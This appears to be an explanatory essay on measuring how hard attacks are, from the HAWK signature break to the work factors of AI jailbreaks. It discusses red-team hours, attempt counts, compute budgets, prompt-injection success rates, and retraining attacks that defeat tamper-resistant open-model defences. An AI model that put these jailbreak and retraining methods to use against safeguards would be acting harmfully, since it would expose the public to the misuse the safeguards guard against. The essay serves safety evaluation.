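*HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, by the company's researchers Straznickas and Weis, describes a three-step attack. The attacker first uses the public key to calculate a second lattice with half as many dimensions, in which the hidden symmetry is one of the shortest vectors, or steps between two lattice points. The attacker then searches for that vector. Finally, the attacker uses Van Gent and Pulles's method to turn the symmetry into a key that can sign messages just as the secret key can.

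Nearly all the cost is in the search, and it grows exponentially with the number of dimensions β that the attacker has to search at once. A common estimate is

cost ≈ 2^(0.292 β).

For HAWK-512, the smaller of the two proposed versions, β falls from 452 to 257, so one search takes about 2⁷⁵ operations instead of 2¹³². A full attack needs many searches, and the totals below include all of them.

| | HAWK-512 | HAWK-1024 |
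|---|---|---|
| Dimensions searched at once, before | 452 | 940 |
| Dimensions searched at once, after | 257 | 513 |
| Operations to recover a key, before | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2²⁸⁸ |
| Operations after, by the proven method | at most 2¹⁰⁸ | at most 2¹⁸² |
| Operations after, by a less certain estimate | about 2⁸¹ | about 2¹⁴⁷ |

Anthropic says the attack effectively cut HAWK's key strength in half, meaning that users would need keys twice as large for the same security. The attack reduces the number of dimensions by nearly half. The exponent of the total work falls by 28% for HAWK-512 and 37% for HAWK-1024 under the proven method, and by almost half under the less certain estimate. Even the smallest of these reductions cuts the work by a factor of about four trillion.

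Both proposed versions of HAWK remain impractical to attack. Straznickas and Weis recovered keys in a few hours on one server, but only for HAWK-256, a deliberately small version that the designers had provided as a challenge. The attack doesn't affect Falcon, a related scheme that NIST is standardising, or lattice cryptography in general. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so no product had to change.

The designers had known about the attack since June. According to The Hacker News (2026), they confirmed it and withdrew HAWK on 29 July, the day after publication. They could have doubled the key size, but HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and larger keys would have made it uncompetitive.

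### How much stronger was the attacker?

The model's advantage over HAWK's reviewers seems to have been more working time and a very broad knowledge of published mathematics. It didn't have better access, because the reviewers already had the full design. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the attack used known tools much more thoroughly and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. He also wrote that too few people have ever studied the hard problems behind this kind of cryptography for anyone to be sure that no good attacks remain.

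The people closest to HAWK agree that humans had nearly found the attack. Van Gent thinks only one modest step was missing. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, told Leiden University that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that a person reached similar results later the same week. That person may have seen Anthropic's paper, so the later result is weak evidence that humans would have found the attack on their own. The near misses are better evidence of how fragile HAWK was, but they are missing from a record that only tracks whether anyone has broken a scheme.

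In June 2026 Cong Ling and three colleagues published an attack that would have been far faster than Anthropic's if four mathematical assumptions they had not yet tested were true. They did not claim to have broken HAWK. Saarinen spent two days implementing the attack with help from AI models, and it worked in 17 of 2,467 trials on a toy version of HAWK and in none of 51 trials on a version twice that size. One of the assumptions was wrong. After Anthropic's announcement, Ling wrote that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis". HAWK alone is weak evidence for so broad a claim, given how much of Anthropic's attack came from human work.

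Candidates in these competitions also failed late before capable AI existed. In an earlier NIST competition, researchers completely broke a candidate called SIKE in an hour on a laptop. HAWK differed in the resources a serious attempt required. Finding the missing step took 60 hours and cost $100,000, with no specialist involved.

Anthropic's work on the AES cipher shows how much effort can matter even when the attacker stays the same. AES is the most widely used cipher of its type, and researchers often study weakened versions of it. When the company first asked Claude to improve on the best attacks, the model reported that it had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find". After a researcher told it several times to keep looking for something new, it found a way to make the best attack on a version with seven of the usual ten rounds 200 to 800 times faster. If the company had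 stopped after the first runs, the failure of one of the world's most capable models would have been misleading.

AES, a heavily studied design, held up much better than HAWK. The improved attack is still far from practical, and it doesn't affect the full cipher. Two researchers took nearly a month to check the AES attack, while anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code and seeing whether the recovered key works.

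### The statement of 5 December 2026

HAWK was only a candidate, but four months later Anthropic (2026) announced, in a joint statement with OpenAI, that each company had independently found flaws in cryptographic methods that internet users already rely on. Each company found the flaws while testing models it had not yet released. The flaws are in the mathematics itself and, according to the statement, "have always existed", so every earlier failure to find them reflected the limits of the people who had looked.

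The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. They also say the findings are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography. According to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026), those papers describe a theoretical method that might one day help break encryption.

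Outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are, and AI companies benefit from appearing to have powerful models. But *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects reports that British officials confirmed the discovery and likewise saw no immediate threat. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had already told operators of the most sensitive government systems on 2 December to speed up their move to the new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

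The joint statement defends this kind of testing by saying that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". That is true, but how much trust depends on who made the attempts. The new standards rest on different mathematics, so they don't share these weaknesses. But much of that mathematics is newer, and Green considers lattices one of the areas where AI has the most room to make discoveries. Moving to the new standards is still clearly sensible, because it replaces methods that have known weaknesses with methods that have none known.

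The NSA also wants operators to build "crypto-agility", the ability to replace an algorithm that fails, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). Kerckhoffs similarly wanted users to be able to change their keys. Replacing an algorithm protects only messages sent after the change. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later, so a message that has to stay secret for ten years must withstand the best attackers of the next ten years.

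## Measuring what an attack costs: expert hours, attempts and computing power

Cryptographers could say how much the attack on HAWK mattered because they measure a scheme's strength by the number of computer operations needed to break it. AI developers more often report only that a safeguard resisted attack, so readers have to guess how hard the attackers tried.

Developers could instead report a system's work factor, the effort it takes to break it. A single number is seldom enough, because luck plays a part and some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. It is better to plot a curve of the attacker's chance of having succeeded against the effort spent. A "resisted attack" result gives only one point on that curve, usually at low effort, and anyone who wants to rely on the system needs to know how much effort it takes before the chance starts to climb. So far researchers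 have measured effort mainly in experts' working hours, attempts and computing power.

### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute times how long its red teamers take to find a universal jailbreak that gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. They have found one for every system they have tested, so the time is more informative than whether they succeeded. They needed 10 minutes for one leading model and more than 7 hours for another released six months later. Both tests covered biological misuse, one of the subjects that developers defend most heavily.

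In his conference talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, the head of the red team, compared different subjects on the same model. Two other sources from 2026 give less precise timings. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times story reprinted in The Star, reports that the team got hacking tips out of the newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The other source is a summary by the security company Penligent of what OpenAI published about the institute's tests of GPT-5.6.

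| Model and subject | Time to a working jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Leading model, biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Leading model released six months later, biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| A single model, biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model, other harmful subjects | About 10 minutes |
| Newest ChatGPT in May 2026, hacking | About 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 before its launch, hacking | Hours, for some of the jailbreaks |

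None of the 2026 times is longer than the longest earlier one. This doesn't show that safeguards have stopped improving, because the 2026 times are for a different subject and Davies says the attackers' methods improve whenever the defences do.

Each of these times comes from one team that succeeded once, and luck matters a lot in a single search. Suppose two models are equally hard to break and an expert has the same chance of success in every minute. The probability that the second search takes at least r times as long as the first is then 1/(1 + r). Seven hours is 42 times as long as ten minutes, so the probability is about 2%. The second model was therefore probably harder to break, but if the chance of success per minute is constant for each model, its average search time could be anywhere from just over 1 to about 1,600 times the first model's.

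The kind of attack the experts needed is better evidence of a real difference. They broke the first model with an attack that was already public, but needed a new one for the second. The two times therefore measure different things, because the ten minutes don't include the work of whoever discovered the public attack.

Developers cause much of the variation between subjects by choosing what to defend. Some add filters for biological misuse only, which is how one model could take 5 hours to break on that subject and 10 minutes on others. A company that published only the 5-hour figure would mislead anyone worried about other subjects. Davies also found that the latest models from different companies took from 30 minutes to 5 hours to break. Attackers can quickly break models that anyone can download, because they can remove the trained refusals with few resources and switch off any filters,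 and the developer can't repair copies already downloaded.

Fixing a jailbreak doesn't necessarily make the next one harder to find. According to Penligent, the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 came out. OpenAI fixed the ones it knew about, but the institute expected more red teaming to turn up similar ones. The time it takes to find the next jailbreak after a fix would measure progress better than a list of fixed jailbreaks.

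Expert hours also leave out the work done by machines. The Star describes four of the institute's experts trying to get instructions for a biological weapon from a chatbot. It refused when they asked directly, so they had a program send it thousands of prompts, and eventually it answered. The experts might spend the same time whether the program sent a hundred prompts or a million.

Counting the expert hours a system has withstood can mislead when attacks can be automated. Human red teamers attacked an early version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check what goes into a model and what comes out, for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. This was evidence of how well the filters resisted people typing prompts by hand, but not automated attacks. Automation later got past such filters, and in February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an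 automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### Attempts

Counting attempts has the advantage that people and programs can use the same unit. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a 1% chance of success per try, an attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 tries. The chance is below 100% because some attackers will succeed two or three times in their 100 tries and others not at all.

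The formula also turns a success rate into a work factor. An attacker needs roughly 0.69/p tries for an even chance of getting through.

| Share of attempts blocked | Chance per attempt | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 7 |
| 99% | 1% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 693 |

A filter that blocks 99.9% of attempts makes an attacker do ten times as much work as one that blocks 99%, even though the rates differ by less than one percentage point. On OpenAI's own set of hacking jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every try were independent, an attacker would need eight tries with Astra, instead of two with Sol, to have at least an even chance of getting an answer. OpenAI backs up the model's refusals with filters and account checks, so getting a harmful answer from the actual product should take more tries.

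Whether attempts are independent can matter more than the percentage a filter blocks. In 2026 a jailbreak technique led the US government to put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the company then added a filter that blocks this technique "in over 99% of cases". If the filter lets through 1% of attempts at random, a user who repeats the technique 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If the filter instead gives the same result every time for the same request, repeating a blocked request is useless. The user would have to find a request the filter misses or a different technique, which the 99% figure doesn't cover.

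When some targets are much harder than others, the formula overestimates how often repeated attempts succeed. Suppose half of a company's agents are immune to an attack, and each attempt on the other half has a 2% chance of success. The average chance is 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts on each agent, the attacker can expect to have broken into only 43% of them, and can never get beyond 50%.

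Real results look more like this than like pure luck. VentureBeat, a technology news site, gives figures from the February 2026 safety report (system card) for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% within 200. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 79% after only eight tries and nearly 100% after forty. So about a fifth of the cases were much more resistant than the first-attempt rate suggested. With safeguards, the success rate within 200 attempts was 57.1%, and in a restricted coding environment no attempt succeeded.

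Attackers can also do better than the formula predicts if they learn from each failure, as they did in Jain and colleagues' contests. The defender can lower the attacker's odds by closing the account of anyone who fails too often.

The newest attack success rates by number of attempts come from the Claude Opus 5 system card, published in July 2026. The technology news site The Decoder lists the rates within 15 attempts on a prompt-injection test by the security firm Gray Swan.

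| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |

These rates are low, but a program can make far more than 15 attempts. If every attempt against Opus 5 had the same independent chance of success, the success rate would reach 49% after 500 attempts. If 2% of the targets were weak and the rest immune, it would stay at 2%. The published figure fits both cases, and an attacker who learns from earlier attempts could do better than either. The same system card reports no successful attacks in 129 tests of browser agents. By the 3/n rule for tests with no successes, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3% for attacks of the same kind.

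Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which followed in September, reports that the newer model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in the card. February's 78.6% success rate can't be compared directly with the later 2% rate, because the tests and the numbers of attempts were different.

### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

A developer may test a model on a thousand queries and then release it to users who send billions. Failures too rare to appear in the test will appear in use, even if the users are no more skilled than the testers. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures before release.

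A model's answers vary at random, so one refusal doesn't prove that the model will always refuse. To get more information out of each query, Jones and colleagues start by estimating how often it would get a harmful answer if someone sent it repeatedly. They call this the query's elicitation probability. For many queries that the model almost always refuses, the probability is small but not zero.

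When each query has its own probability, the formula for repeated attempts becomes

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Much of this risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. A test of 1,000 queries probably won't include the worst query in a million, so Jones and colleagues estimate how bad that query would be by extrapolating from the worst queries in the test.

For any n, let p be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. If the method's assumption holds, plotting

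−ln(−ln p)

against ln n gives a straight line for large n. The assumption comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics behind estimates of hundred-year floods. In simpler terms, −ln p shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold.

In an invented example, the worst query in 100 gets a harmful answer 0.1% of the time, and the worst in 1,000 gets one 1% of the time. If p is the probability of a harmful answer, −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. The forecast assumes that it will fall by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries.

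| Number of queries | −ln p | Success rate of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 13% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 1.4 | 26% (forecast) |

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. To check the method, they had another model write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For most of the checks, they calculated the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than collecting and judging thousands of full answers.

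Of the forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, however, and the average miss across the forecasts was less than two percentage points.

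A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time and made larger errors.

Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller check, closer to real use, in which they collected full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how many contained a key piece of harmful information. Their forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. In 75% of cases, they also correctly predicted whether the worst query would work more than half the time.

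The forecasts can also help a red team decide how to spend its budget. Jones and colleagues imagined a red team that could buy queries from a cheap, weaker model or at most a tenth as many from a stronger one. Following the forecasts led to the better choice 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the same choice. When the choice changed the result by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. In one case the weaker model was the better choice because it could make ten times as many attempts. Testers who use only the strongest attacker they can afford may therefore miss an attack that a weaker one would have found with more attempts.

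The method predicts what happens when the same kind of attacker makes many more attempts, but not when a stronger attacker arrives, because Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, and none of their simulated attackers adapted. They also checked the forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test. Forecasting from a thousand queries to a billion would cover a millionfold increase, about a thousand times the largest increase they checked.

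### Computing power

Attempts are a poor unit for comparing different kinds of attack, because one attempt can cost a hundred times as much as another. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore count arithmetic operations. Running a model takes about

2 × N × L

operations, where N is the number of parameters (the values the model learned in training) and L is the length of the text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model with four billion parameters needs about two trillion operations to handle 250 tokens. One step of a gradient attack involves more than a hundred runs of the model, while a simple attack needs only one.

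Ehghaghi and colleagues use these counts to plot what they call a risk-compute curve. They attack each model with 200 harmful requests, allowing up to ten queries for each request. The curve plots the share of requests that have succeeded after each number of queries against the average number of operations used. They compare models by the compute to 50% risk, which is the average number of operations at which half of the requests have succeeded.

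Ehghaghi and colleagues used this to test whether safety training had worked on Qwen3-4B, a small model that anyone can download. Its developers had also released a version with extra safety training, called SafeRL. The researchers tried three attacks on both versions. The first disguises the request using ready-made templates, the second uses another model to reword the request after each refusal, and the third is a gradient attack, which needs full access to the model.

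| Attack | Success within ten queries, original | Success within ten queries, SafeRL | Trillions of operations to 50% risk, original | Trillions of operations to 50% risk, SafeRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made disguises | 86% | 83% | 21.2 | 24.5 |
| Rewording by another model | 98% | 75% | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| Gradient attack | 36% | 67% | Never reached | 189.0 |

A tester who used only the rewording attack would have concluded that the extra training made the model clearly safer, and one who used only the gradient attack would have concluded the opposite. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because the results varied by only a point or two over ten repetitions. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that SafeRL was trained on attacks in ordinary language, whereas gradient attacks produce strings of text unlike anything in its training.

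The attacker's budget also affects which model looks more robust. Against the rewording attack, the original model held up better at small budgets, and SafeRL overtook it only at larger ones. Testing at a single budget would not have shown this reversal.

A real attacker would choose whichever attack works best. Of the three, ready-made disguises are the cheapest way to reach a 50% success rate against either version, and the extra training raised that cost by only about 16%. The highest success rate of any attack within ten queries fell from 98% to 83%. The training therefore helped a little against such an attacker, but much less than the results for the rewording attack alone suggest. The gradient result is less alarming than it looks for this model, because an attacker with full access could instead retrain it to stop refusing altogether.

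The effort an attack takes also differs by subject. For SafeRL, reaching 50% with ready-made disguises took about five times as much computing power for harassment as for cybercrime. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute found a similar imbalance in the hours their attacks took, although biological misuse was the well-defended subject in their tests.

A curve of attack success against effort applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Ehghaghi and colleagues followed the Tulu 3 model through the stages of its training. After the first stage, in which it learned to imitate good answers, ready-made disguises succeeded 50% of the time, and reaching that level took 52.4 trillion operations. In the finished model they succeeded 90% of the time, and reaching 50% took only 25.7 trillion. A developer who published the first-stage result for the finished model would have overstated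 the computing power needed to reach 50% by a factor of about two.

Counting operations has its own weaknesses. Between the smallest and the largest of three Qwen2.5 models, the compute to 50% risk for the gradient attack rose twentyfold, but the largest model is also about 15 times the size of the smallest. Much of the increase therefore comes from the extra compute needed to run a larger model, whoever is attacking it. With ready-made disguises, the compute to 50% risk rose only by a factor of 2.8. The totals also include the compute used by a model that judges whether each answer is harmful, though a human attacker could judge this by reading the answer. When the target runs on a company's own computers, the company does much of the computing and the attacker pays only the subscription.

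### Whether expensive attacks matter

Nasr and colleagues test against attackers with ample computing power, while Ehghaghi and colleagues want tests to reflect real budgets. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that attackers choose whatever gives the best return, so a defender only needs to make attacks too expensive for the people likely to try them. Making an attack more expensive could then protect a system as effectively as lowering its success rate.

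Measuring the effort and computing power an attack takes can help people choose between defences, even if every defence fails against an unlimited attacker. Delay can also be valuable in itself. The UK AI Security Institute points out that strong safeguards on the leading models give society time to prepare, which it calls an adaptation buffer, before the same abilities become cheap and widely available.

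But the argument assumes that every attacker has to pay the full price. With a universal jailbreak, the main cost is finding it. If that costs F and each later use costs v, then n uses cost

F/n + v

each. Suppose that a jailbreak takes seven hours of an expert's time at $200 an hour, an invented rate. Someone with a single harmful question would have to pay $1,400, which might well be enough to put them off. If 1,000 people share the jailbreak, finding it costs them $1.40 each. So a high price protects a system only if the developer finds and fixes the jailbreak before many people have used it.

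The effort needed to break a defense can also drop suddenly, as it did for Constitutional Classifiers when automation replaced people typing by hand. The capability-gap curve of Panfilov and colleagues suggests that better attacking models will reduce it further.

How much an attacker will spend depends on what they stand to gain. A fraudster trying to steal a few hundred dollars from each victim will give up if an attack costs more than that, and Ehghaghi and colleagues are probably right about this kind of crime. A state or a well-funded group that wants help with a weapon could spend millions. A realistic budget for the most dangerous requests may therefore be close to the large budget Nasr and colleagues assume.

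The measure that matters is the effort required by the easiest attack, and nobody knows how much that is. Testers can measure only the attacks they think of, and somebody may later discover an easier one. The lowest effort they find is therefore an upper bound on the true work factor.

Ehghaghi and colleagues found a possible shortcut. They ran the compute-heavy part of a gradient attack on a model with half a billion parameters and used the resulting text against Qwen3-8B, which is about 16 times as large. The attack succeeded 15% of the time with a fraction of the usual computing power and without access to the larger model's internal values. More computing hardly helped, so this attack could never have reached 50%, but 15% is enough for an attacker who needs only one answer in seven.

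None of their three attacks adapted to a particular defence, and they expect adaptive attacks to need fewer resources than they measured. Someone usually has to put a lot of effort into finding an attack before anyone can measure how little effort it takes to repeat. If a red team stops after an hour because it expects the attacker to give up by then, it can't find a jailbreak that takes seven hours to discover, even though the same attacker might later copy it in a few minutes.

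## Testers with more skill and access than the expected attacker

Developers who can't tell how hard real attackers will try can test their models against attackers stronger than any they expect. Engineers similarly design buildings to carry several times their expected load. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) applies this margin of safety to language models. If a model withstands testers who can do everything an attacker can do and more, it should withstand the attacker too.

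If an attacker can do even one useful thing that the testers couldn't, the testers' failure to break a safeguard doesn't show that the attacker will fail, even if the testers were more skilled. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) mentions the TL-15 rating, given to safes that withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. An amateur with the same tools will also fail, but the rating doesn't cover an amateur who brings a tool that wasn't in the set.

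### Ways to strengthen a tester

The easiest advantage to give testers is information. Testers who already know how a filter works don't have to spend days finding out. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) say red teamers should know at least as much about the safeguards as attackers will know after launch.

Besides calculating gradients, testers with access to the model's internals can alter the numbers it computes while it reads a request, which somebody using a chatbot through a website can't do.

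Developers can give testers a version of the model without safeguards to find out what an attacker would gain by getting past them. If that version can't help with a weapon, the safeguards matter much less. Testers can also score a jailbreak by comparing the answer they extracted with the answer the unprotected version gives.

Letting testers retrain the model gives them even more power. Attackers can retrain an open model too, so a test that allows it is realistic. For a closed model, allowing it provides a margin of safety, unless the company lets customers retrain the model or somebody steals it.

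A bounty, a cash reward for each working attack, brings in more testers. Suppose one person in 500 would think of a particular attack. A team of ten has a 2% chance of including such a person, while a pool of 1,000 has an 86% chance. But an unclaimed bounty has the weakness Schneier identified in cracking contests, because the right people may not have tried. The developer that Clymer and colleagues imagine also buys jailbreaks on the black market when the price falls to what an amateur attacker might pay.

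### Can retraining predict attacks that nobody has seen?

Che and colleagues tested whether attacks that change a model can reveal its vulnerability to prompts nobody has tried yet. They took Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and applied eight "unlearning" methods, which train a model to lose particular knowledge, in this case biology that could help someone make a weapon. They saved eight versions from each method and added one that another team had published, for 65 models in all. They measured the knowledge with a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%.

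They then tried to bring the knowledge back with 11 attacks. Five changed only the prompt, and the other six changed the model, for example by disturbing its internal calculations, removing parts of it or retraining it for at most 16 steps. The table shows the best version from four of the eight methods.

| Unlearning method | Test score before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best attack on the model itself | Conversation quality before attack, out of 10 |
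|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Someone who tried only prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed the knowledge, but brief retraining brought nearly all of it back. For six of the eight methods, a single step of retraining raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. One step seems far too little to teach a model that much biology, so the knowledge was probably still there. TAR resisted retraining best, but it had left the model barely able to hold a conversation.

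On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two retraining attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks. As a harder check, the UK AI Security Institute ran a prompt attack known only to the co-authors from the institute. Retraining matched or beat it on 60 models. On the other five, a developer who relied on the retraining test would have underestimated what a prompt could do. Sixty out of 65 is a good record, but it is weaker evidence than 65 separate models would provide, because every version came from the same small model and nearly all were snapshots of eight training runs.

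The retraining results also overstate, often by a lot, what prompts can do. With representation rerouting, the best prompt reached 28% and retraining reached 66%. A company that offers such a model only through its website would greatly overestimate what its users could do if it relied on the 66% figure. A model that passed the retraining test would probably resist prompts as well, but failing the test doesn't mean that prompts will work. In this study, no model that could still converse properly passed.

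Milder changes, such as removing parts of the model or retraining it on harmless text, were more useful for prediction because they tended to work on the same models as the prompt attacks. When Che and colleagues used four attacks to predict the worst prompt result, the correlation with the true result was modestly higher if the four included attacks on the model itself (0.83 rather than 0.77).

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

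In 2025 OpenAI used retraining to help decide whether to release its open model gpt-oss. Developers of earlier open models had estimated the danger by measuring how often the released version refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that a determined attacker will modify the released version.

OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They took the role of this attacker, using the company's own best training methods. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, until it refused almost none. They also trained one version on biology, with a web browser, and another on problems from hacking competitions.

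The released model refused to answer a set of questions about creating biological threats, so it scored about 0%. After retraining, it beat the human experts' score of roughly 20%, though it still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained model with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained model was one point better than o3 on one test and worse on the rest. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, the two were about equal. Retraining hardly improved its hacking, partly because gpt-oss had never refused those tasks. No model completed a simulated network attack without hints.

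OpenAI's researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities of existing open models, which contributed to the company's decision to release it. They had retrained gpt-oss but not the rival open models, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. On the other hand, an attacker might get more out of the model than they did, because their training data was limited, their tools were simple, and they didn't put back the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also warn that a series of releases could add up to a large risk even if each adds little.

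Despite these gaps, the test was much more informative than a count of refusals. Such tests are still rare. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, know of no other leading open model whose developer reported one before release.

### Defences that failed when the retraining changed slightly

Some researchers try to build open models that resist harmful retraining. Qi and colleagues retested two such defences, RepNoise and TAR. RepNoise's designers had reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after retraining on up to 10,000 examples. TAR's designers, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), called it the first method to prove robust under their red-team tests, which used 28 attacks, mostly variations on retraining.

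RepNoise's designers had always presented the retraining examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran the attack five times. At two of the settings they tried, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

TAR failed in much the same way. Its designers had reported that, of three retraining attacks, two recovered none of the model's weapons-related biology knowledge and one recovered part of it, bringing the model's test score to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, as an attacker with a copy of the model could, and the best run of each scored above 60%, close to the undefended model's score.

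Then the testers changed the retraining schedule slightly, and the attack worked consistently. TAR had relied largely on making the first few steps of retraining unstable. The 28 attacks amounted to a static test, because most were versions of one method and nobody had adjusted them to how TAR worked. TAR's designers had found that one common form of retraining largely broke the defence, but they didn't emphasise this in their claims. TAR had also cut the model's score on school mathematics problems from 74% to under 5%.

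Later attacks didn't need retraining. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reports that two simpler methods raised the attack success rate on such defences from under 10% to between 16% and 97%. According to Casper and colleagues, designers often report that a defence survives thousands of retraining examples or more, while outside testers have found none that lasts beyond several hundred steps. Even thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and tens of dollars. The designers' claims are also hard to compare because each team chooses its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) runs the same nine attacks on 21 models to make comparison easier.

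### From red-team hours to predicted harm

To decide whether to release a model, a company needs an argument that connects its test results to harm, which other industries call a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes the British defence ministry's definition, which begins "A structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". Some safety cases argue that a model isn't capable of serious harm, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. Clymer and colleagues worked out an example for a closed model that is capable of it, so the argument depends entirely on the safeguards.

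Their expected attacker is an amateur with less than $30,000 who spends at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The red teamers are professionals, and their greater skill provides the safety margin. They try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many answers each person gets and how long it takes. If the safeguards would have led to a ban, the developer adds the time needed to get a new account. This produces a curve for each red teamer that shows the number of answers obtained against the time required.

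The developer then estimates the harm per year:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The integral is the average chance of success. Safeguards reduce this average by making the same progress take longer. If an attacker needs 20 days to collect the necessary answers from an unprotected model and 40 more to evade the safeguards, they now need 60 days to reach the chance of success they would have had after 20.

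In the following invented example, 1,000 people a year make an attempt, and each success does $100 million of damage. Someone who collects all the answers has a 1% chance of success. Without any AI assistant, there would be 0.1 successes a year, or $10 million of damage. The last column shows the damage above that baseline.

| Assistant | Days needed | People who persist that long | Expected successes per year | Harm added per year |
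|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | 20 | 300 | 3 | $290 million |
| With safeguards | 60 | 20 | 0.2 | $10 million |
| With safeguards, after a universal jailbreak spreads | 22 | 280 | 2.8 | $270 million |

If the company's limit is $50 million, it can release the assistant with safeguards, but it must act if a universal jailbreak appears. The developer described by Clymer and colleagues keeps the red team working after release and lets it search the internet and black markets for new jailbreaks. When the developer estimates that the risk will exceed the limit, it has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

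The month is arbitrary, as they say, but they checked it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. The risk took three months to cross the limit because attackers still needed time to use the answers. A month would be much too slow for an attack that takes only a few days.

The red team measures only how long it takes to evade the safeguards. Experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the damage and how long people keep trying, with little evidence. With 10,000 attempts a year instead of 1,000, the assistant with safeguards would add $100 million of harm and exceed the limit, although the red-team result would be the same. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with very uncertain inputs. Choosing cautious values for all the inputs makes the case safer, but it can also produce false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

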